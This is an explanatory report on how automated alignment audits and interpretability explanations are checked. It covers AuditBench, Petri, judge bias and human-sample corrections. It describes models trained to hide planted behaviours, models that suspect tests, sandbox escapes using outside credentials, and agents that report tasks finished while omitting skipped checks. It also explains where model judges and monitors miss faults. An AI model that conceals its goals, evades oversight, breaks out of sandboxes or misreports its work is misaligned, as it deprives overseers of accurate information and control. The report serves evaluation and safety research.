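These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and mostly tested question answering, so larger models or newer methods may do better. A natural language autoencoder's explainer starts as a copy of the subject model. This makes a factual mismatch between the two less likely, but it also makes it harder to tell whether an answer came from the activations or the explainer's memory. When the describer and subject are different models, Li and colleagues suggest collecting questions that the two answer differently. If the describer switches to the subject model's answer when it receives the activations, it is probably reading them.

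## Who checks the conclusions of an automated alignment audit?

An alignment audit looks for unwanted tendencies in a whole model, such as flattering users, pursuing a hidden goal or evading oversight. One audit can involve thousands of test conversations, so developers now have language models play the user, question the subject model and read the results. When researchers have planted a behaviour in the subject model, the judge model can compare the audit's findings with a known answer. Audits of models about to be released have no known answer, so their conclusions depend on how a judge model, and sometimes a person, interprets the transcripts.

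### Claude in nearly every role

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for auditing agents to investigate. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that presents itself as "PRISM-4", a fictional assistant, and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another is subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

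The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from conversations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, and others from documents describing it, such as accounts of fictional evaluations. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the team used two kinds of training to make the models keep it secret. The stronger kind also used confessions as examples to avoid. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training.

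The subject models are built on Meta's Llama, but Claude models did most of the other work.

| Task | Model |
|---|---|
| Acting out the behaviour in training conversations | Claude Sonnet, in a "helpful-only" version with reduced safety training |
| Inventing the scenarios and playing the user | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Writing the fictional background for the documents | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Writing 40,000 documents per behaviour | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
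| Investigating the finished model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Writing test prompts for the agent's best tools | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Judging whether a tool's output would help an auditor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Deciding whether the agent found the behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning |

Some of the agent's evidence is also text that a model wrote or selected. One tool returns descriptions of the subject model's activations, written by a second model trained for the purpose. Another lists sparse-autoencoder features with their labels, but only after Haiku 4.5 has removed the features it considers generic. If Haiku 4.5 wrongly removes an important feature, the agent never sees it. The agent is also Haiku 4.5, so it might have dismissed that feature too.

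Full investigations were too expensive to repeat for every design decision, so the team tuned the tools with a cheaper test. Sonnet 4.5 read a tool's output and a description of the planted behaviour, then judged whether the output would help an auditor who did not know what that behaviour was. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to the agents, which underused good tools or misread their output. For example, when a model had been trained to become more excitable over a conversation, one tool's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

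Using Claude both to act out the behaviours and to look for them could make them easier to find. One Claude model acted out what it understood "flattery" to mean, and another then looked for flattery. If both have the same idea of how flattery sounds, the second may recognise this version more easily than one that arose by accident. Repeating the experiment with training conversations written by people, or by another developer's model, would show whether this matters.

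### What the answer key settles

When an investigation ends, the agent reduces its findings to at most ten predictions. Sonnet 4.5 compares these with the description of the planted behaviour and decides whether any captures it. It is instructed not to accept vague or general observations. Sheshadri and colleagues report no human check of these verdicts.

Even so, most of the verdicts are probably right. The judge is given the answer, so it only has to compare two short pieces of text, not work out how the subject model behaves. Khan and colleagues found that model judges with an answer key agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. A person could also check a sample of verdicts quickly without reading the investigations.

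Allowing ten predictions gives a lenient judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts an unrelated prediction one time in 50, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that found nothing would still succeed in 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% of runs. The judge in *AuditBench* seems stricter than that, at least for some behaviours. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent with no special tools got credit in only one of 16 runs.

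An agent might also succeed by listing common faults. Flattery, self-promotion and invented citations are among the 14 behaviours, and anyone who knows the field could name them without questioning the model. A baseline of ten predictions written without access to the subject model would test this, but all 13 tool sets that the team compared include at least ordinary chat. There is some indirect evidence against pure guessing. Deferring to users who are wrong is one of the best-known faults of language models, yet the agent with ordinary chat identified it in only 17 of 64 runs.

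The table gives the main results. Each figure is an average over 16 runs on each of the 56 models.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
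| Any one of these three methods, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The last row shows an error that the answer key exposes. Models whose activations had been pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads. A judge without the key would have seen the subject model admit to misbehaving in the transcript, and would probably have accepted a report based on that admission.

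The best result depends heavily on how the team planted the behaviour. Asking a model to continue raw text worked in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the milder secrecy training, and in 82.6% on those with the stronger kind. The overall average was 58.0%, so the rate on models trained with conversations must have been about 31%. The difference makes sense, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own fault may reproduce part of one when given an opening line. A released model is unlikely to have been trained on documents describing its unknown faults.

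### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic reported on three agents, which it also tested against planted behaviours. The first investigated a model trained to conceal a goal. Four human teams had already tried the same challenge, and three succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The agent succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

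That is less than one might expect from pooling. If runs succeed independently 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

$$1 - 0.87^n$$

which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. If the system pooled many more than four runs, then either the agents often made the same mistakes or the system failed to pick out the right finding. A person who receives several conflicting reports on a released model has the same problem and no answer key. The researchers had also used this challenge while developing the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

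The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. This is a stronger check than asking a judge whether the test looks well designed, because a test that flags every model would fail it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The result therefore measures the agent and human review together, and does not show how many behaviours a model judge would have found in the same transcripts.

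### What planting leaves untested

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, and the agent is told this. It is not penalized for always reporting ten problems. In a real audit, the subject model might have no serious fault, and all ten confident reports would then be false alarms. Even when the agent succeeds, most of its predictions may be wrong, and someone without the answer key would have to work out which one is right. Giving agents some models with no planted behaviour, without telling them which, would measure how often they report a problem that doesn't exist.

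Planted behaviours may also be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. Faults that emerge gradually from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Anthropic likewise cautioned, in discussing its own agents, that artificial behaviours may not represent those of real models.

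Researchers can only plant faults that they, or the models helping them, have thought of. A high success rate on 14 familiar faults does not show that an agent would notice an unfamiliar one. If the people and models that design an audit all overlook some kind of behaviour, nobody plants it, so an agent's inability to detect it does not lower the success rate.

After training the models for *AuditBench*, the team used a language model to scan 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted. In 20.3% of them, the model under investigation continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger secrecy training. The team traced the problem to the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of an answer.

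The success rate could not have revealed this fault, because the agents were told to ignore garbled text and formatting faults, and the judge gave credit only for the planted behaviour. A language model did notice the fault when asked to look for anything unplanned. The scan also flagged other behaviours, but the team could not reliably reproduce them in about 17,000 new responses.

The team confirmed the real fault without relying on a judge's opinion alone. It corrected the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated its experiments. In a targeted test of the worst model, the share of responses flagged for the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few that remained were false alarms. Audits of released models could use the same approach when a judge reports something unexpected, if the auditors can access the training data or at least sample the behaviour again.

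### Five judges and no answer key

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool for auditing models without planted behaviours. A researcher writes a short scenario. In one, an AI financial adviser learns that its operators will update it the next day to favour risky investments with higher fees. An auditor model plays a partner at a wealth management firm and simulates the client files, and the subject model responds. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, including deception, self-preservation and misaligned behaviour in general.

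The researchers used five models as both auditors and judges to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. Two were from OpenAI (GPT-5 and o4-mini), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4) and one from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The five models formed 25 pairings of auditor and judge for each of 111 scenarios, so each of the 14 subject models produced 555 transcripts and received 2,775 sets of scores.

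The judges were not perfectly consistent even with themselves. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the correlation between its scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. This limits how closely two different judges can agree. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the judges' correlations with their own repeated scores, then roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{underlying}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

If each judge's scores have a reliability of 0.8, the scores of two judges with identical standards would correlate at only 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.6 would mean an underlying correlation of 0.75. Some disagreement between judges is therefore noise, which averaging reduces.

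Averaging scores does not remove a consistent bias. GPT-5 gave GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini lower scores for misaligned behaviour than the other judges did, but its scores for other developers' models were closer to theirs. General leniency would not produce that pattern. The two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did. Anthropic says there is slight evidence that some judges favour their own model family.

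Without correct scores for the transcripts, the comparison can't show whether GPT-5 was too lenient with OpenAI's models or the other judges were too harsh. Averaging the scores of five judges does limit the effect of one judge's bias. If GPT-5 scored OpenAI's models 0.10 too low on a scale from 0 to 1, that would lower the average by only 0.02. But averaging wouldn't help if all five judges overlooked the same fault.

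The scores also depend on the judge's instructions. The researchers refined these for Claude Opus 4.1, which may put other judges at a disadvantage. o4-mini tended to give either 1 or 10 and scored concerning transcripts too low compared with the other judges, so the researchers advise against using it as the only judge. They suspect that instructions written for it might help. Some judges also marked transcripts as misaligned when the instructions told them not to, apparently because something else in the transcript seemed worth flagging. Adding separate scales such as "disappointing behaviour" seemed to reduce this.

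The researchers deliberately left "misaligned behaviour" broad, and they expect reasonable people to disagree about what it covers. They recommend that users read a representative sample of transcripts themselves before relying on the scores.

### Who judges the models that companies release?

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's part, which used a version of Claude Opus 4 as the auditor and Claude Opus 4 as the judge for both companies' models. The judge did not see which model it was scoring, except in rare cases where a model named itself. Staff read Claude's summaries of the conversations and reviewed results by hand.

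Any bias the judge had toward its own family was too weak to put Claude first on everything. Bowman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as Anthropic's own models or better, and that Claude Opus 4 was the most likely to report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. OpenAI tested Claude models in parallel using different methods, which provided a second opinion.

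Hiding a model's name from the judge prevents only the favouritism that depends on the name. The judge may still treat a habit as normal because it shares the habit. For example, if a subject model reports a task as finished without mentioning that it skipped a check, a judge that would have written the same report may see nothing wrong with it.

Anthropic later tested directly whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card (the developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, the effect was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for Haiku 4.5. This is reassuring about bias from labels, but the test could not detect a shared habit such as the skipped check.

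Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company's broader automated audit has a similar structure. For Mythos Preview, *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes one model investigating and a separate one judging, in 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Handwritten scenarios bring in human ideas about what to look for, which helps because Anthropic found that 2025 models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch.

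In February 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model was "mostly evaluated by Claude". A Claude model probably also judged the audits of autumn 2026, since Claude judged the 2025 exercise and Anthropic wrote Petri's original instructions with a Claude judge in mind. If so, the judge and the subject model belong to the same family.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) calls the automated audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test and reports that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far. The audit covered roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026).

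People can't closely read every transcript from a large Petri audit. Transcripts often run to tens of thousands of tokens. If 2,000 scenarios each produced one transcript of 20,000 tokens, they would total about 30 million words. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 2,000 hours, or a full working year. Petri uses the judge's scores to direct researchers to the most interesting transcripts.

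The judge's false alarms are much easier to discover than its misses. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 transcripts show a real problem, and the judge flags 100, including 30 of those 40. People who read the flagged transcripts will correctly dismiss 70 of them, but they will never see the other ten problems unless they also sample transcripts the judge passed. If the judge missed those ten because they all involve a habit it shares with the subject model, such as not mentioning skipped checks, the habit will not appear in the audit's findings.

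### Judging whether a model suspects a test

An audit is less informative if the subject model behaves differently because the conversation looks like a test. An auditor model's writing style can make it look like one. In an early version of Petri, the word "curious" appeared 233 times as often in simulated user messages as in real ones, and simulated users asked nearly six times as many questions as real users.

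A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so, so Anthropic also examines its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means signs of suspicion in the model's internals are connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

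No planted answer shows which transcripts involved suspicion, so a misreading by the investigator could go unnoticed. The score also includes the causal claim that suspicion shaped a choice, which nobody can establish just by reading. To test that claim, researchers would have to weaken the internal signs of suspicion and see whether the choice changes.

Even if the 43% is accurate, it doesn't show whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. A suspicious model might behave more carefully than usual, or it might take a harmful action because it believes the consequences aren't real.

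### Reviews from outside the audit

Anthropic uses other evidence alongside its automated audit. One of its system cards covers reports from people who tried the model before release, monitoring of the model's use inside the company, and a review of training data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons for thinking that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely. One is the alignment assessment, and the others include experience with earlier models and an analysis of how the company trained the current ones.

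Both documents also contain Claude's review of the assessment. Claude could find a contradiction or a weak argument, and a person could then check whether the criticism was correct. Claude's approval would be much less useful, because it would add no independent evidence.

Events outside the audit can also change the conclusion. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic reported slightly worse audit results and raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in light of incident disclosures. Three weeks later, Anthropic kept the estimate at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, although that model had the best audit results to date.

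Outside organisations also test the models. METR and Frontier Design examined Opus 5.5 before its release. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also lists the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The independence of these evaluators depends partly on their methods. The institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. If it also used Petri's standard instructions and a Claude judge, it could repeat Anthropic's errors. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit organisation, so that people will see its results as neutral. Petri is now independent of Anthropic, but its users still have to choose a judge.

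Some audit questions can be answered without a model's judgment. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs. Most of the tasks could only be solved by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. In principle, a program can detect this use from the computer's logs, so a bias shared by two Claude models need not affect the result. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and how much of the improvement would remain if it believed the situation was real can't be determined from the logs.

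## Which independent checks work, and what do they cost?

No log records whether an explanation of a feature is right, as one can record which files a model opened. To check an explanation without relying on a similar model's opinion, researchers have to make their own measurements. They can change the subject model and observe the effect, test a feature without describing it, use graders from other developers, or ask people to check a sample.

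### Changing the feature

If a feature makes a model write about reputation, strengthening it should produce more words about reputation. Paulo and colleagues found such a feature in Gemma 2 9B. It had no simple explanation in terms of the texts that activate it, and its detection score was only 0.6, but its effect on the output was easy to describe.

Their method, intervention scoring, measures how well an explanation matches an effect like this. For each feature, they take 30 passages and cut each one off at the first token on which the feature fires. The subject model continues each passage twice, by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each continuation and calculates how probable the explanation is as a description of what the text has an unusual amount of. With *z* for the explanation, *g* for the normal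 continuation and *i* for the altered one, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\bigr]$$

Suppose the explanation is "numbers", and Llama gives it a probability of 2% after the normal continuation and 8% after the altered one. That passage contributes log(8%/2%), or about 1.39. An explanation unrelated to the change contributes about zero.

Intervening on a feature strongly enough can make a model repeat a single word, which is trivially easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal intervention strength, measured by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token predictions. Features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than features from a random one, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones. Intervention scores correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores, so a feature that looks inexplicable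 from its inputs may still have a clear effect on the model's output.

The continuations are the subject model's actual output, so they can contradict an explanation that both language models rate as plausible. But a language model still grades the outcome, and in this experiment Llama 3.1 8B also wrote the explanations. If it misread the subject model's output when writing an explanation, it may misread it again when scoring. It might also favour certain wordings, so the score can still be exploited. Where an explanation names particular words, a program could count them instead. Swapping activations between prompts, or weights between attention heads, needs no grader.

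Researchers can also test an explanation by writing new texts that fit it and checking whether they activate the feature. One explanation described a feature as responding to third-person singular verbs, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it. The real trigger, according to He and colleagues, was the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so a judge could easily have approved the first explanation.

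Interventions require access to the subject model's weights, which outsiders usually lack. Intervention scoring requires generating 60 short continuations per feature and searching for the right intervention strength. It does not show when the feature normally fires or whether it has the same effect at its ordinary strength. In an audit, the result may also need interpreting, as the false confessions in *AuditBench* showed.

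### Testing a feature without describing it

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose use a test called intruder detection. The grader sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. Markers show where the feature fired in the four activating texts and are placed on random tokens in the intruder.

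The researchers took the test on 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated at 0.84 with theirs. Scores from two models from different developers, Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ 32B, correlated at 0.89 with each other but only 0.77 and 0.78 with the researchers' scores. The two models could agree more with each other because they make the same errors, or because the researchers' scores are noisier, since those were based on 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature and the models' scores on 100.

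If a check uses no explanation, no wording can exploit the grader, but the check doesn't test the text that a researcher will eventually read. A feature that fires on "stop" only after a negation could easily pass, and someone could still label it "the word 'stop'".

A feature with two meanings can also pass, because all four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. If the feature fires strongly on "intim" and weakly on "inst", each set will probably contain only one of them and look consistent. Paulo and Belrose also ran a version that could reveal this, in which all five texts activate the feature but one comes from a different tenth. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time, so for many features weak and strong activations differ noticeably.

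Intruder detection is most useful alongside an ordinary score such as fuzzing. If a feature scores well on intruder detection but badly on fuzzing, the explanation is probably the problem. If the reverse happens, the fuzzing items may contain a shortcut.

The test needs a capable grader, since Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time. A version that needs much less compute uses a tiny model to measure whether activating texts resemble one another, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human results. Such substitutes may not even measure the same thing. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that standard interpretability measures for autoencoders on image models did not correlate with one another, and it used a study with human users to validate its own measure.

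### Graders from other developers

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system in which language models write test questions, answer them and grade one another's answers. When the system scores a model, it can exclude every judge made by that model's developer. A researcher could apply the same rule to explanations by excluding judges made by the developer of the model that wrote the explanation.

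Dropping those judges left every ranking unchanged and moved scores by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Apartsin and Aperstein conclude that a mixed panel is robust to favouritism within a family. But dropping them would also change nothing if judges from all developers made the same mistakes.

Another of their results suggests that this can happen. Judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google marked 573 answers to questions with known solutions and agreed on every one. Their marks correlated with the answer key at 0.86, so all three sometimes disagreed with the key together. The judges may have been right in some of these cases, since exact matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

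The system can also give more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel. Agreement identifies good judges only if the bad ones make independent errors. The weighting protected the system against judges that answered at random, even when six of them joined four competent ones. But when five judges with the same bias joined the four competent ones, the biased group received all the weight and the ranking reversed.

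Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a panel provides. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

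$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. As *k* grows, the value approaches $1/\bar\phi$, so no panel with this correlation could exceed 2.6 votes, however large it was. At 0.56, the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found among three frontier judges, three judges would be worth 1.4 votes and the limit would be 1.8.

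The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the majority view was not always the only right answer. But even on RewardBench, where the preferred answers are less disputable, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

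Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. The average correlation between judges was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's value to 1.9 votes. Kohli also gave more accurate judges more weight, which helped little.

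A mixed panel of judges is harder to exploit if its members' biases point in different directions. In *CoEval*, one judge tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.18 between length and score), and another tended to give them higher scores (0.23). The correlation for the whole panel was 0.01. Padding an explanation would gain little from such a panel, though it would still work if every judge liked long answers.

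Adding a second or third model as a judge is cheap. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 answers and estimated that human scores would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. However, most of the benefit of adding judges comes from the first few.

### Correcting a judge with a human sample

People can't check 10,000 explanations, but they can check a sample large enough to measure how often the judge is wrong. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that sample to correct the judge's average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the calculation for pass-or-fail verdicts.

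Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 explanations. People and the judge then both grade another 200, chosen at random from the same source. The judge wrongly passes 30 of them (15%) and wrongly fails six (3%). Its pass rate is too high by 15 − 3 = 12 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 68%.

The uncertainty comes from both sets. If *p* is the judge's pass rate on the *n* explanations that only it graded, and *a* and *b* are the shares of the *m* human-checked explanations that it wrongly passed and wrongly failed, the variance is

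$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{a + b - (a-b)^2}{m} = \frac{0.16}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.1656}{200} \approx 0.00084$$

The square root is 0.029, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 5.7 points. The true rate is therefore 68%, give or take about 6 points.

Nearly all of that margin comes from having only 200 human checks. Grading a million explanations instead of 10,000 would reduce it only from 5.7 points to 5.6. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 760 human checks.

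The table compares other ways to use the same data. PPI++ is a version of the method that gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the share of explanations that are true from the share the judge passes overall, using the rates at which it passes true and false explanations.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 0.8 points |
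| 200 human checks alone | 68% | 6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 68% | 5.7 points |
| PPI++ | 68% | 5.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 68% | 9.5 points |

The judge alone has by far the smallest margin but is wrong by 12 points. With PPI++, its 10,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 93 extra human checks. That reduction in human checking is modest and may have a limit. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no such correction can more than halve the number of human labels needed when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. This limit would apply to any model that grades its own explanations.

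The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst here because this judge passes 47% of false explanations. It has an advantage when the human sample contains a different mix of true and false explanations from the rest, which is partly why *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind. The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

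PPI++ should do at least as well as the human checks alone when the human-checked sample is large, but it can do worse when that sample is very small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human-labelled items. In the example above, 15 checks would leave a margin of about 20 points.

If the people who check the sample are right, the correction accounts for all three failures, because it measures the judge's errors whatever their cause. But it corrects only the average. About 1,500 of the 8,000 explanations the judge passed are probably false, and nobody knows which ones. The sample must also come from the explanations the researcher intends to use. If the researcher keeps the best of ten, people need to check a sample of the ones kept.

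### What people can and can't check

The price of a human check depends on the task. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had people test explanations of neurons in image models for $0.72 per explanation. People only marked which images contained the concept the explanation named, and a program compared their marks with the neuron's activations. They didn't need to know anything about neural networks because they were simulating the neuron rather than judging the explanation.

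Marking every image three times would have cost about $600 per explanation. The researchers reduced the cost by mostly showing images on which the neuron was active and the concept was likely to appear, then giving those images less weight in the calculation. They also needed fewer people per image because they combined people's marks with predictions from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text.

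The second saving makes the human check depend partly on a model's predictions. The raters made errors about 13% of the time. If two of them say that an image contains a lizard, the combined probability is 31% if SigLIP's prior estimate was 1%, and 98% if it was 50%. The explanation method that ranked first in the comparison also relied on SigLIP, which might have given it an unfair advantage. It still ranked first when the researchers replaced SigLIP's predictions with a fixed 1%, although the methods in second and third place, which had been close, swapped on one of the two networks.

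Crowd workers can recognise familiar concepts such as lizards, but Oikarinen and colleagues warn that non-experts may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge. If people don't understand an explanation and answer at random, the corrected pass rate will move towards 50% whatever the truth is. Even experts may disagree, as the two raters of agents' experiment plans did in Khan and colleagues' study.

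Deference to the judge is harder to notice. Suppose the people in the example above see the judge's verdict first and adopt it in half the cases where they would have disagreed. The judge then appears to wrongly pass 7.5% and wrongly fail 1.5%. The corrected rate becomes 74%, with a margin of 4.1 points, so the range no longer includes the true rate of 68%. If the people always deferred, the estimate would be 80% with a margin of 0.8 points, so it would look most precise when they had contributed nothing.

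Human raters should judge each explanation before they see any verdict. Including some deliberately false explanations would show how often raters miss an error. Checking claims about things nobody can observe, such as whether a model secretly suspects a test, requires an intervention or a subject model with a planted answer, because adding more human raters will not help.

### A protocol in order of cost

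The following steps combine these checks with the controls from earlier sections to test a new method that explains 1,000 features. The grading prices are Paulo and colleagues' estimates for fuzzing. If a method fails an early step, the later ones are unnecessary.

1. Calculate the best score that a simple rule can reach without the explanations. If it is high, repair the test items. This takes some programming but no language model.
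2. Grade the real explanations, shuffled ones and near misses with a few false details. Include weak activations and near-miss texts, and repeat everything on a second draw of texts. With Llama 70B as the grader, six runs cost about $41. If the real explanations don't clearly beat the near misses, the scores say little about their details.
3. Add an explainer and a grader from another developer, and have each grader score both sets of explanations. With Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as graders, this costs about $140 and reveals any same-family bonus. Use intruder detection on features where the scores are low or the graders disagree.
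4. Intervene on about 100 randomly chosen features. Use a program to measure the effect wherever the explanation is specific enough, and a language model only for the rest.
5. Have people check 200 randomly chosen explanations without seeing the scores, and use the results to correct the judge's pass rate. This would cost about $144 at the crowd workers' price for images, or $500 to $750 at Yang and colleagues' estimate for written answers. If each check means reading an audit transcript of 20,000 tokens, it takes about 200 hours.
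6. If the method is an auditing agent, test it on models with planted behaviours and on some with none, without telling it which are which. This is usually the most expensive step, because someone has to train the models.

Anyone who then trains the explainer on the scores has to repeat the fifth step afterwards, with new explanations and with human answers not used in the training.
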